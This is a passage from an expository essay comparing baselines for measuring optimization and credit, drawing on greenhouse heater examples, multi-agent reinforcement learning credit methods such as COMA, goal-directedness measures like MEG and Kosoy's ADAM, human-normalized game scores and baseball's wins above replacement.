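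If we treat zero as the no-op and start just after dusk, the heater stays at full power with the first controller and turns off with the second. Ignoring the little warmth left from dusk, a heater that is off all night has the same effect as no controller, so p = 1/2. The first controller scores 3.5 bits and the second 0.875, even though the plants would look the same under both.

If we try to avoid this by defining the no-op as sending no signal at all, the answer depends on the heater, since some heaters keep their last setting when the signal stops and others shut off for safety. Similarly, many trains brake automatically unless the driver keeps a handle or pedal pressed, so a driver who does nothing stops the train.

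Some systems have no null action. A chess player, for example, has to move, whereas a Go player may pass. A simple thermostat's switch is either open or closed, and calling one of these positions "nothing" is a convention. For these systems, the no-op baseline is undefined until someone picks an action to stand in for inaction, and the score depends on which action they pick.

### Clamping an agent's action

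Researchers who train teams of agents have faced this choice for more than twenty years. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents often share one reward for the team's result. In a large team, an agent can hardly tell whether the reward went up because of its own actions or everyone else's. Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* notes a similar problem with stock options at a large company, where each employee has a hard time seeing how their own work moves the share price.

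The two NASA researchers gave each agent a reward that subtracts the score the team would have received if that agent had acted differently:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z with agent i's action replaced by cᵢ)

Here z lists the actions of all the agents, G is the team's score, and cᵢ is a fixed action to which we "clamp" agent i. Other researchers call Dᵢ a difference reward. Wolpert and Tumer called their version the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. The subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent i did, so for any choice of cᵢ, a change in agent i's action that raises Dᵢ raises the team's score by the same amount.

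The film suggests removing the agent, and often a null action amounts to that, but the formula allows any clamp. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains difference rewards as a comparison with the team's reward without the agent. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of ways to assign credit when training language models, explains them as replacing the agent's action with a default. The two descriptions match only if the default action has the same effect as removing the agent.

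Wolpert and Tumer also tried clamping to the agent's average action, which is a cheap approximation to another reward, the aristocrat utility. As Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, define it, leaving out a scaling factor, this reward averages the team's score over the agent's possible actions:

AUᵢ = G(z) − sum over all actions a of f(a) × G(z with agent i's action replaced by a)

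If the weights f(a) are the agent's actual probabilities of choosing each action, the reward measures how much better the chosen action was than the agent's usual behavior. Wolpert and Tumer pointed out that once an agent starts pursuing its aristocrat utility, its behavior changes, so the probabilities change and the utility it was pursuing is out of date.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, returned to the formula because they thought it unclear, in general, how anyone should choose a default action. Their method, COMA, uses the agent's own policy in place of a default:

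Aᵢ = Q(s, z) − sum over all actions a of πᵢ(a) × Q(s, z with agent i's action replaced by a)

Q(s, z) is an estimate of the team's total future reward if the agents take the actions z in situation s. A neural network called the critic learns to estimate Q, so there is no need to run an extra simulation for each agent. πᵢ(a) is the probability that agent i's policy assigns to action a in the agent's current circumstances. Foerster and colleagues use Aᵢ only to decide which direction to adjust the policy in. The subtracted sum changes as the policy changes, but on average it has no effect on that direction, so the difficulty with the aristocrat utility doesn't arise. They tested COMA on small battles in the computer game StarCraft, with a separate agent controlling each unit, and it did significantly better on average than other methods of the same family.

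### Two heaters, four answers

An example with two agents shows how much the choice of clamp matters. Another greenhouse has a large heater that can supply 0, 6 or 9 units of heat and a small one that can supply 0 or 4, each run by its own agent. Tonight the plants need 10 units. The team scores 10 points for supplying exactly that and loses a point for every unit too many or too few. The large heater supplies 6 and the small one 4, so the team scores 10.

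If we clamp the large heater to 0, the team supplies 4 units and scores 4, so the large heater's credit is 10 − 4 = 6. If we instead clamp it to its average setting, (0 + 6 + 9) ÷ 3 = 5 units, the team supplies 9 units and scores 9, so the credit is 10 − 9 = 1. We can compute this even though the heater's dial has no 5-unit setting.

For the aristocrat utility with equal weights, the large heater's settings of 0, 6 and 9 units give scores of 4, 10 and 7, which average 7, so its credit is 10 − 7 = 3. COMA instead weights the scores by the agent's policy. Suppose the large heater's agent picks 6 units with probability 0.8 and each of the other settings with probability 0.1, while the small heater's agent picks each of its settings half the time. The large heater's average score is then 0.4 + 8 + 0.7 = 9.1, and its credit is 10 − 9.1 = 0.9.

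| What replaces the agent's action | Credit for the large heater | Credit for the small heater |
|---|---|---|
| Null action (heater off) | 6 | 4 |
| Average action | 1 | 2 |
| All actions, equally weighted (aristocrat utility) | 3 | 2 |
| All actions, weighted by the agent's own policy (COMA) | 0.9 | 2 |

The large heater scores higher in two rows and lower in the other two. Switching it off would hurt the team more, but its agent usually makes the right choice, so tonight's choice was only a little better than its usual one.

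As the large heater's agent learns to pick 6 units every time, its COMA credit falls to 0, even though the team would still lose 6 points without it. An agent's COMA credit averaged over its own policy is always 0, however good or bad the policy is. This is harmless in training, where the aim is to find out which actions to take more often, but it means the average can't be used to measure how much an agent contributes.

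All four methods give each agent the same best action, because each subtracts a term that the agent's own choice doesn't affect. The clamp still matters in training because the subtracted score contains much of the same noise from the other agents as the original score, and a good clamp cancels more of it.

Wolpert and Tumer tested this in *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains* on a problem in which 60 agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with y visitors scores y × e^(−y/3), which is highest with three visitors. The best arrangement therefore puts three agents on each of six nights and the other 42 on the seventh.

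They tried clamping an agent to staying at home, to attending every night, and to attending a seventh of each night, none of which was a move the agents could make. With the one-seventh clamp, the team quickly came close to the best possible score, and with the stay-at-home clamp it did quite well. With the every-night clamp, it learned about as poorly as when every agent received the team's score.

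The results changed when each agent had to attend several nights a week. At three nights, the every-night clamp did almost as well as staying at home. At six nights, it matched the average clamp, as expected, since attending six nights out of seven is nearly the same as attending all seven. The average clamp did well throughout, but comparing only the other two baselines on the original problem would have led to the wrong conclusion about the versions with more nights.

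### Teams of language models

The same choice arises again with teams of language models that cooperate through written messages. Sometimes there is a natural null action. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a method that runs an agent's whole policy in identical situations, once with a query for information and once without, and bases the agent's credit on the comparison. Not asking is an ordinary action for the agent, so the baseline is easy to interpret.

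Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained pairs in which a Thinker writes reasoning and a Solver uses it to answer a mathematics problem. To credit the Thinker, they subtracted the Solver's reward for answering alone from the pair's reward. They couldn't credit the Solver this way, because without the Solver there is no answer to mark, so they gave it a signal that combines the pair's result with the Solver's result alone.

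In the main comparison, on 500 mathematics problems, this method did better than giving both agents the same reward by 1 to 2.2 percentage points for all four models tested. Results on other sets of problems were mixed, and one model's accuracy on a competition set dropped from 57.5% to 45%. The method also needs extra computation, so the two approaches weren't compared on equal computing budgets.

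Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, object to measuring an agent's credit by deleting the agent. The next agent then receives an empty message, which it would rarely or never receive in normal use, and this may cause part of the change in the team's result. According to their analysis, deletion measures the value of the agent's presence, but training requires the value of a particular message. Deletion adds the same error to the credit of every message the agent could have sent at that point, so it still ranks those messages correctly. The error differs between agents, however, so comparisons between them can be wrong. Rewarding all the agents for the team's result is cruder because it doesn't distinguish between them at all.

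They instead rewind the run to the point where the agent wrote its message, substitute other messages that the same model might have written, and let the rest of the team finish each time. They then compare each message's result with the average result of the others. On a two-agent team, with four runs for each message, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16 runs. Two such reference rankings correlate at only 0.73 with each other, so 0.69 is close to the best possible. A critic trained on the same runs reached 0.29.

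Rewinding gives a correct comparison only if the written record contains everything that affects what happens next. This condition fails if, for example, an agent has already changed something in the outside world that nobody can undo. Like COMA, the method gives an agent no credit for any message when all its possible messages are equally useful. *From Reasoning to Agentic* classifies both this method and the one from Li and colleagues as leave-one-out analysis, but Li and colleagues leave out an agent, while Chen and colleagues compare each message with an average that excludes it.

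With continuous actions, such as steering a car, nobody can list all the alternatives. Foerster and colleagues had suggested estimating COMA's average from a random sample of actions. Huang (2026), in *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control*, objects that the critic may have had too little training on the sampled actions to score them properly. Huang also rejects a default chosen by the designer, because a good choice requires detailed knowledge of the task. In Huang's simulated highway, for example, a car that takes the apparent null action of steering straight ahead may hit an oncoming vehicle.

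Huang picks the default at random from the agent's past actions, so the default improves as the agent does. Huang reports that using one such action works better than averaging several. In teams of two to seven cars, the method outperformed COMA and the other methods Huang tried. However, the random choice does not depend on the current situation. The default on a clear road may be a sharp left turn that once avoided a collision, in which case a car that keeps its lane gets credit for not swerving.

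## Comparing with random behavior

If it's unclear which action counts as doing nothing, we can let chance act in the system's place. In the greenhouse, a die picks a new heater setting every hour. It may cook the plants at nine in the evening and freeze them at two in the morning, and only rarely does a whole night go well. The temperature stays in range with probability p = 1/64, so

expected bits = 7/8 × (−log₂ 1/64) = 7/8 × 6 = 5.25

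expected-utility difference = 7/8 − 1/64 = 55/64

Both figures are higher than they are under the removal and no-op baselines. A gardener who saw only the 5.25 bits would think the controller was very effective, even though half the nights need no heater.

"Random" can also mean several things. We can pick the outcome, the action at each step, or a whole policy at random, and if we pick a policy, we can weight all policies equally or favor simple ones. Each version gives the greenhouse a different p.

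### Random outcomes, actions and policies

Yudkowsky's original count is equivalent to drawing the outcome uniformly at random. If the only outcomes are "in range" and "out of range", then p = 1/2. Splitting "out of range" into "too hot" and "too cold" lowers p to 1/3 and raises the controller's expected bits from 0.875 to about 1.39.

Drawing an outcome at random also ignores how hard each outcome is to reach. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two adjacent buttons, one that brings about the best possible world by your own ranking and one that gives you a taco. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible worlds and the one with the taco is exactly halfway up the ranking, pressing the first button scores 100 bits and pressing the second scores 1, even though, as the commenter complained, the two presses are equally hard.

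If the baseline is instead a random button press, the best world has a default probability of 1/2, so reaching it scores 1 bit. The taco scores 0 because it is the worse of the two reachable outcomes. With this baseline, a system gets credit only for choosing well among its available actions. The baseline is also easy to test, because anyone who can run the system can run a random one in the same environment.

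The effect of random actions depends heavily on the environment. Marklund and colleagues point out that an agent pressing random keys in Minecraft would hardly affect anything, so its expected performance would be only slightly below that of the world without it. In other environments, random actions could wreck nearly everything, and expected performance would be closer to what Marklund and colleagues call the orthogonal value. The researchers therefore reject random actions as a substitute for either of their reference points. Random actions are also destructive in the greenhouse, where the plants are safe one night in 64 with a random heater and every other night with no heater.

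Drawing a whole policy means choosing a rule at random once and then following it. Suppose the thermometer has only three readings (cold, fine and warm) and the heater has four settings. A rule assigns a setting to each reading, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules. Suppose also that a rule drawn uniformly from these gives a good night with probability p = 1/8. This is higher than the probability with the hourly die, because a single draw can give a sensible rule for the whole night, while the die must land on a suitable setting every hour.

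The advantage depends on how much information a rule can use. If a rule could also depend on the hour, it would have a separate setting for every combination of hour and reading. No combination would come up twice in one night, so drawing such a rule uniformly would be the same as rolling the die every hour, and p would again be 1/64.

We can also draw simple rules more often than complicated ones. "Leave it off" and "heat when cold" take fewer words to state than a rule with a different setting for every reading, and both do fairly well. Suppose this raises p to 1/4.

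| What chance picks | p | Expected bits | Expected-utility difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two outcomes | 1/2 | 0.875 | 3/8 |
| A heater setting every hour | 1/64 | 5.25 | 55/64 |
| One of 64 rules, all equally likely | 1/8 | 2.625 | 3/4 |
| One of 64 rules, simple ones more likely | 1/4 | 1.75 | 5/8 |

Another way to draw a whole policy is to randomly initialize a neural network. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses such a network as the prototype of an "uninformed" policy, meaning one with no information about the environment or the true reward. Some uninformed policies may be better than others, so the paper's baseline is the best performance any of them can achieve. An uninformed policy usually does badly, but according to the paper its lack of information keeps it from producing extremely bad outcomes. An agent that knows its environment well and pursues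 the wrong objective can do far worse.

This argument is convincing where doing great damage takes skill. It doesn't fit the greenhouse, where a saboteur could ruin every night but hourly die rolls would already ruin 63 nights out of 64.

### Game scores with a random floor

Researchers who train agents to play video games often report scores on a scale with two baselines. As Marklund and colleagues describe it, Mnih and colleagues set the scale in 2015 so that 0 is the performance of an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random, and 1 is the performance of a human:

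human-normalized score = (agent − random) ÷ (human − random)

If random play earns 20 points, a human earns 120 and the agent earns 100, the agent's normalized score is (100 − 20)/(120 − 20) = 0.8. The units cancel, as they do in the scale for catastrophes, so researchers can average over games with different scoring systems.

The average can mislead if random play is nearly as good as human play in one of the games. Suppose random play earns 100 points, a human 110 and the agent 160. The agent's score is (160 − 100)/(110 − 100) = 6. If the same agent scores 0.5 in nine other games, its average over all ten is 1.05, slightly above the human score of 1, although it did worse than the human in nine of the ten games. The median, 0.5, better reflects its typical performance.

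The random score is useful only if researchers measure it under the same conditions as the agent's score. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) is about a set of games with program-generated levels, which let an agent train on some levels and be tested on others. The usual statistic, the gap between the two scores, means little until we know how far both are above random play. A small gap is supposed to mean that the agent has learned something general, but an agent that presses buttons at random also has almost no gap, because it does about equally well on old and new levels.

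The paper measures this floor with an agent that picks uniformly at random from the games' 15 actions. The trained agents and the random one play the same levels, with 128 episodes on each of three sampled sets of levels.

It also matters which policy researchers compare with the floor. A trained network usually outputs a probability for each action, and researchers can either sample from these probabilities or always take the most probable action. The paper notes that these are different policies unless the network gives nearly all the probability to one action at every move. It treats the sampled policy's score as the main result because that is the policy the training produced.

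### How rare is a policy this good?

The p in the greenhouse table is the chance of a good night under a random rule. We can also count the rules that do at least as well as the controller's. Suppose exactly two of the 64 rules, including the controller's own, keep the temperature in range on at least 7/8 of nights. A rule drawn uniformly is that good with probability 2/64, or 1/32, which gives 5 bits. This is Yudkowsky's method applied to policies instead of outcomes.

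Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, has developed several versions of this idea, at first under the name goal-directed intelligence. The plainest one is in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which she wrote with Alexander Appel:

g = −log Pr( a policy drawn from ξ does at least as well as the agent )

Here ξ is a probability distribution over policies, which the two authors call the baseline policy mixture, and "at least as well" means with no higher expected loss. They suggest a simplicity prior for ξ, which gives more probability to policies with shorter descriptions. In the greenhouse, "heat when cold" has a short description. If such a prior gives the two good rules a combined probability of 1/8, the controller scores 3 bits instead of 5.

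This version takes the goal as given and doesn't penalize complexity. That works for a greenhouse controller, whose purpose everyone knows. To find out whether an unknown system has a goal at all, however, we have to search through possible goals, and then the formula no longer works. For any behavior, even a stone's, some utility function gives 1 to exactly that behavior and 0 to everything else. Only identical behavior scores as well on that function, so every sufficiently complicated behavior would get a high score.

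Kosoy's later measure, which she calls the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure or ADAM, deals with this by charging for the goal. *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023* includes this variant:

g′(π) = maximum over U and M of [ −log Pr( a policy drawn from ξ does at least as well as π ) − K(U, M) ]

U is a utility function, and M is a universal computer that determines which environments the agent considers likely. "At least as well" now means at least as much expected utility, given those beliefs. K(U, M) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the pair, the length of the shortest program that outputs both. The made-up utility function that rewards only the stone's exact behavior takes about as long to describe as the behavior itself, so subtracting K(U, M) cancels the credit and leaves a score of roughly zero.

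In the greenhouse we can leave out M because the environment is known. The controller scores 3 bits before we subtract the length of the goal's description. If describing the goal of keeping the temperature in range takes 3 bits or more, no bits remain, and we learn no more by calling the controller an agent than by stating its rule. That seems right for a thermostat. A system scores high only if its goal is much shorter to describe than any policy that pursues the goal equally well.

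Kosoy slightly prefers another version, which has no probability in it:

g(π) = maximum over U and M of [ K(simplest policy that does at least as well as π) − K(U, M) ]

g′ can't exceed g by more than a constant. If the simplest good policy is a 10-bit program, for example, a simplicity prior gives it a probability of about 1/1,024. The probability of drawing some good policy is then at least about 1/1,024, so its negative logarithm is at most about 10 bits. Kosoy doesn't know whether g′ can be much smaller than g. She prefers g because she could establish a certain property for it but not for the others.

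She also conjectures that random policies are rarely agents. A policy generated at random is usually complicated, since most long strings of coin flips have no short description. But she expects most such policies to score low, because complicated behavior doesn't necessarily serve a simple goal. If the conjecture is true, it supports using random policies as the baseline.

Kolmogorov complexity ignores computing time, so even a perfect chess player scores few bits. A short program can play perfectly by searching every possible continuation to the end of the game, although no real computer could finish its first move. The simplest policy that plays at least as well as any given chess player is therefore short too. Kosoy treats the present measure as tentative and expects to replace Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also accounts for computation.

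### Predicting a mouse better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also compares a system with chance, by measuring how much better we can predict its actions if we assume that it pursues a certain goal than if we guess uniformly. The idea behind this measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who, like Yudkowsky, justified attributing a goal by how well it predicts behavior.

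Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse sees where it is and then moves one way. Getting the cheese has utility +1 and missing it has utility −1. This mouse goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8. To compute its MEG, we first need to predict what a mouse that wants cheese would do.

We can't simply predict that it always goes toward the cheese, since an agent can pursue a goal without being perfect at it. So for every level of success a mouse could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible. Randomness here means entropy, and choosing the policy with the most of it avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how well it does. For a single decision, these policies have the form

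probability of an action = e^(β × expected utility of the action) ÷ (the same term summed over all actions)

The number β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it goes toward the cheese more often. A negative β describes a mouse that avoids cheese.

Then we pick the β that best predicts the real mouse. Here that is the β for which the model also goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8, which works out to ln 2, or about 0.69. To score the prediction, we take the logarithm of the probability it gave to each move and average over the mouse's actual moves:

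0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

A uniform guess gives each direction a probability of 1/2 and scores ln ½ = −0.69. The difference is the MEG:

MEG = −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

This score uses natural logarithms and is equal to about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, or 1 bit, and one that moves at random scores 0.

A system that can't affect its supposed goal also scores zero. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best β is then half as large and the predictions stay the same. MEG is based on an older method that doesn't adjust β this way. With β fixed at 1, the model's log probability for a perfect mouse's move is −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with doubled ones, so the mouse would look more goal-directed just because we changed the units.

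MEG doesn't measure how much the mouse gains. Because the scale of the gains doesn't affect the score, a mouse that always picks the slightly larger of two crumbs scores the same 1 bit as one that always picks food over a trap. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit with respect to the cheese, because avoiding it that reliably differs from random behavior. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse's score a minus sign, but they leave it out for simplicity.

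"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) in a small simulated world, a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top row. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, and wind sometimes pushes it toward the cliff. In one experiment, the agents usually made the best move and otherwise moved at random. The more often an agent moved at random, the closer its MEG was to 0.

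The other experiment kept the agents optimal but made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four along each edge. MEG with respect to the task's own reward went down, because more policies do well at an easier task, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent was trying.

MEG can also search over many possible utility functions and report the best score. This score stayed high on the easier tasks. The optimal agents headed for the nearest goal squares, so they looked strongly directed at those squares. Those squares are harder to reach by accident than the goal region as a whole.

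The search over utility functions has to be limited, however. With enough of them to choose from, every deterministic policy has the maximum MEG with respect to its own actions, which is the same problem as with the stone. Kosoy penalizes complicated goals, whereas MacDermott and colleagues measure goals over variables other than actions, such as where the agent ends up. Someone then has to choose these variables, and the score may be misleadingly low if they leave out the one the agent cares about. Computing MEG also requires being able to run different policies in the environment, so recordings alone aren't enough.

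Later work has kept the random baseline but moved away from prediction. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) compares what a language model achieves on a task with what it could achieve if it fully used its capabilities. A score of 0 means random performance, 1 means full use of its capabilities, and a negative score means worse than random. This resembles the human-normalized scale, except that the model's own ability sets the top.

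One task is to build towers of a certain height from blocks, which requires measuring the blocks accurately. A model that measures badly won't build the best tower, but it can still score close to 1 if it does its best with the measurements it has. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated what the model could do. Researchers have to measure the capabilities separately, which they can do only for tasks where they can identify which ones matter. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the 2025 study showed that goal-directedness in language models is different from performance and carries over between tasks.

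The 2026 paper is more skeptical of judging by behavior. Observers can in principle work out an agent's goal from experiments, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent is an optimal maximizer and generalizes perfectly to new environments. Language model agents probably don't meet these assumptions, so the paper looks inside the model for representations of the goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes conceptual and technical problems with MEG, finds difficulties with looking inside models as well, and proposes studying how goal-directed behavior arises in simulations.

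### Adding useless options

Every version of the random baseline draws from a list of possible actions, and someone has to decide what goes on it. For example, if a panel has two buttons and only one opens a door, a random press opens it half the time, so a system that always presses the right button scores 1 bit. Adding six buttons that do nothing lowers the random success rate to one in eight, so the system now scores 3 bits for pressing the same button and opening the same door.

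| | p | Bits | Expected-utility difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two buttons, one works | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Six useless buttons added | 1/8 | 3 | 7/8 |
| Six working buttons added instead | 7/8 | 0.19 | 1/8 |

The expected-utility difference changes too, but again only the number of bits can grow without limit. Bits also add up over a sequence of decisions, so a system that gets through ten such doors in a row scores 10 bits with the small panels and 30 with the large ones.

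MEG has the same weakness. Its maximum for one decision is the logarithm of the number of available actions. If the mouse could also make six other moves that never lead to cheese, a perfect mouse would score 3 bits instead of 1. The mouse that succeeds 80% of the time would go from 0.28 bits to about 1.72 without behaving differently. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score can depend on how finely we describe a decision.

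Human-normalized scores also change, but less. Suppose a human earns 100 points, and useless buttons reduce the random score from 20 to 0. The normalized score of an agent with 50 points rises from 30/80 = 0.375 to 0.5, and that of an agent with 200 points falls from 180/80 = 2.25 to 2. Both move toward 1. As long as the human beats random play, useless buttons can't move an agent's normalized score from below the human's to above it.

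The random baseline is partly defensible for MEG. MacDermott and colleagues interpret their measure as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed and not purely random, and a decision with more options gives more opportunity to see such evidence. If we suspected that something was pressing buttons blindly, finding the right one of eight would be better evidence against that suspicion than finding the right one of two. So 3 bits correctly measures the evidence in the eight-button case. But it doesn't measure how much the system changed the outcome, and blind button-pressing is often not a serious possibility. Adding six pointless moves for a mouse to ignore also doesn't make the mouse more determined.

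One way to fix the scores is to give less weight to complicated options, as Kosoy does. Suppose the shortest description of the working button gives it a probability of 1/2, and all the other buttons share the remaining half. Then success still scores 1 bit, however many useless buttons we add.

The drawback is that simplicity depends on the language of the descriptions. In a language where the working button has a probability of 1/32, the same press counts as 5 bits. Changing from one general programming language to another changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. This bound is negligible for a policy that takes millions of bits to describe, but for a door panel or a greenhouse it may be far larger than everything we want to measure. Also, no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so in practice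 we would have to use an approximation and justify it.

We could instead count buttons with the same effect as one option. The six new buttons and the old one that didn't open the door all do nothing, so the panel has two options again and the score returns to 1 bit. To do this, we have to know what every button does and decide which differences count, since a button that makes a faint click does not have quite the same effect as a silent one.

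The most practical solution is to fix the list of actions before testing anything. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* does this by giving the trained agents and the random one the same 15 actions. If a game responds to only five of them, the other ten still lower the random score, but that lower baseline is the same for every agent, so the ranking of agents on that game doesn't change. However, scores are only comparable between systems tested with the same list. A score of three bits with one list and one bit with another may reflect the same skill, and developers who choose the list for their own product can make it look better by adding actions.

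Even an agreed list of options can give useless scores. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has 2¹⁶ tokens, or about 65,000. A writer choosing tokens at random produces gibberish and fails practically every task. If only one answer is correct, the model scores 16 bits for each token in that answer. Solving a very hard problem with a one-token answer therefore scores 16 bits, while copying a 100-token sentence scores 1,600.

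## Comparing with a default or typical agent

Copying a 100-token sentence scores 1,600 bits against random typing, even though any literate person can do it. The typical-agent baseline instead replaces the system with an ordinary agent in the same situation and lets that agent do the job in its own way. The default distribution p describes the outcomes that agent would produce. If an ordinary writer copies the sentence correctly 99 times out of 100, a correct copy scores −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.01 bits. Human-normalized game scores use a person as the ordinary agent, and some proposals for penalizing an AI's side effects use a weaker policy.

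In the greenhouse, the ordinary agent is a cheap thermostat that switches the heater on when it gets cold and off when it gets warm. It keeps the temperature in range 15 nights out of 16, so p = 15/16, and

expected bits = 7/8 × (−log₂ 15/16) ≈ 0.08

expected-utility difference = 7/8 − 15/16 = −1/16

The plants are fine on 75 of 80 nights with the thermostat and on 70 with the controller. The controller therefore loses 5 nights relative to the thermostat, although it gained 30 relative to removal and 65 relative to the no-op baseline.

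The two figures have opposite signs because a score in bits can't go below zero. One possible fix is to score the thermostat against itself, which gives 15/16 × 0.093 ≈ 0.087 bits, and subtract that from the controller's 0.081. The result, about −0.006, has the right sign. The sign is always right when there are two outcomes, because the result equals the expected-utility difference multiplied by −log₂ p.

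Subtracting the default's own score can fail when there are three outcomes. In the earlier example, with utilities 0, 3 and 4 and a default probability of 1/3 for each, the default scores 0.72 bits against itself. Subtracting this leaves −0.14 for the reliable system, which raises expected utility, and +0.07 for the gambling system, which lowers it.

Yudkowsky thought that people judge solutions against this kind of baseline all the time. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he wrote that we give little credit to an obvious solution, even one that a chimpanzee or a snail would find very hard, because we reach it without noticeable effort. He gave this as one reason why people said in 2008 that AI had made no progress. The programs of the time did worse than the solutions any person finds obvious, so they just looked stupid.

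A capable baseline can hide a system's progress, as in this made-up example. Suppose an ordinary person solves a puzzle 15 times out of 16, random guessing solves it once in 1,024 tries, and a program improves from one success in 1,000 tries to one in two. Against the ordinary person, the program's expected bits rise from about 0.0001 to 0.05, which looks like no progress. Against random guessing, they rise from 0.01 to 5. The expected-utility difference rises by 0.499 with either baseline, because subtracting the same number from both results doesn't change the gap between them.

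Yudkowsky also warned against using human impressiveness as the basic measure, because defining it would require describing a lot about humans. For example, people give all of a program's solutions together no more credit than they give to writing the program. Deep Blue's programmers did their work once, but the chess computer had to find its moves again in every game.

### What usually happens and what people expect

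An "ordinary" agent can be one that does what usually happens or one that does what people are entitled to expect. The thermostat's success rate of 15/16 applies when it is set correctly. Suppose most owners nearby set theirs carelessly, so that the average thermostat succeeds on only 3/4 of nights. The controller then does better than the average thermostat by 1/8 and worse than a properly set one by 1/16. The choice of baseline could therefore favor either a company selling the controller or a customer asking for a refund.

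Custom and expectation often go together. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives the example of a man who decides not to tip his waiter. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and almost always get them, it sounds right to say that he harmed the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, it doesn't sound right, even though the waiter misses out on the same money.

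Their hospital example is harder. An AI system that looks for tumors in brain scans is more accurate overall than human doctors, but it misses one patient's operable tumor and the patient dies. Both sides agree that a human would probably have caught it. The family compares what happened with a diagnosis by a human. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so the comparison should include only outcomes that could have occurred under that policy. If the system finds 95 tumors in 100 and doctors find 90, the hospital is right that patients do better on average, but the family can still be right about this patient.

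### Averaging over many starting states

A typical case doesn't have to involve another agent. Altair has drafted a measure, which he calls counterfactual optimization, that compares what happens from one starting state with what happens on average from many. Each state gets a score in bits, as in Yudkowsky's original count. The gain over a period is the score of the final state minus the score of the starting state, and then we subtract the average gain:

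counterfactual optimization = gain from this starting state − average gain over a set of starting states

Subtracting the average gain of similar systems removes improvement that tends to happen anyway. Suppose a greenhouse is in the best half of all states at dusk, which scores 1 bit, and in the best sixteenth at dawn, which scores 4, for a gain of 3 bits. If greenhouses in a large sample gain 2 bits overnight on average, this greenhouse's counterfactual optimization is 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

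Unlike expected bits, this measure can be negative, but sometimes for the wrong reason. A greenhouse that is in the best sixteenth at both dusk and dawn gains nothing and scores −2, although its plants did at least as well as the others. We could avoid this by sampling only greenhouses that start the night in a similar condition.

The sample must also include greenhouses with different equipment. If they all have the same controller, their scores average exactly zero, however good the controller is. An agent's COMA credit also averages zero over its own policy. Altair's draft allows either every possible starting state or a statistical sample, so someone still has to decide what to include.

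### Baseball's replacement player

Baseball analysts measure a player's value by how many more games his team wins with him than with someone else in his place. Wins above average (WAA) compares him with an average major-league player. Wins above replacement (WAR) compares him with a player a team could get easily and cheaply, usually from the top minor league. Baseball-Reference's *WAR Explained* defends using a replacement player because average players are fairly rare and can be expensive. When a star gets injured, his team usually has to play someone much worse than average.

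In 2013, Baseball-Reference and another statistics site, FanGraphs, agreed on a common replacement level. A team made up entirely of replacement players would win 29.4% of its games (.294 in baseball notation), or about 48 out of 162. Since the average team wins half its games, Sports Reference (2013), which runs Baseball-Reference, calculated the total for the league's 30 teams as

30 × 162 × (0.500 − 0.294) ≈ 1,000 wins above replacement

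Baseball-Reference previously set the replacement-level winning percentage at .320, and FanGraphs set it at about .265. A sportswriter complained that the pitcher Jack Morris was worth 39.3 wins on one site and 56.9 on the other. FanGraphs' *Unifying Replacement Level* traced the gap to the baseline. Both sites rated Morris slightly above average, but FanGraphs compared him with a worse substitute, and the difference added up over a very long career.

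FanGraphs also checked whether the new level was realistic. Of the 628 players with at least 6,000 plate appearances (turns at bat), all but one had a career total above zero. This is evidence that the level isn't too high, because teams wouldn't keep players for ten seasons if they could easily find better ones. The level could still be too low, since players who last that long are mostly good. To help check for that, FanGraphs looked at 24 players whom teams had picked up for almost nothing. Over two seasons and more than 10,000 plate appearances, they were worth almost exactly zero wins in total.

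An average baseball player scores zero against the average by definition. Against a replacement, an average full-time position player (anyone but a pitcher) is worth about two wins a season, according to FanGraphs' *What is WAR?*. Changing the baseline shifts the best players' scores by about the same amount. In *WAA vs. WAR* (2019), Campbell Gibson found that the top ten position players of 2018 averaged 5.8 wins above average and 7.9 above replacement. He also noted that the Los Angeles Angels won 80 games and lost 82 that year, and their players' total was +0.2 wins against the average but +35.0 against replacement.

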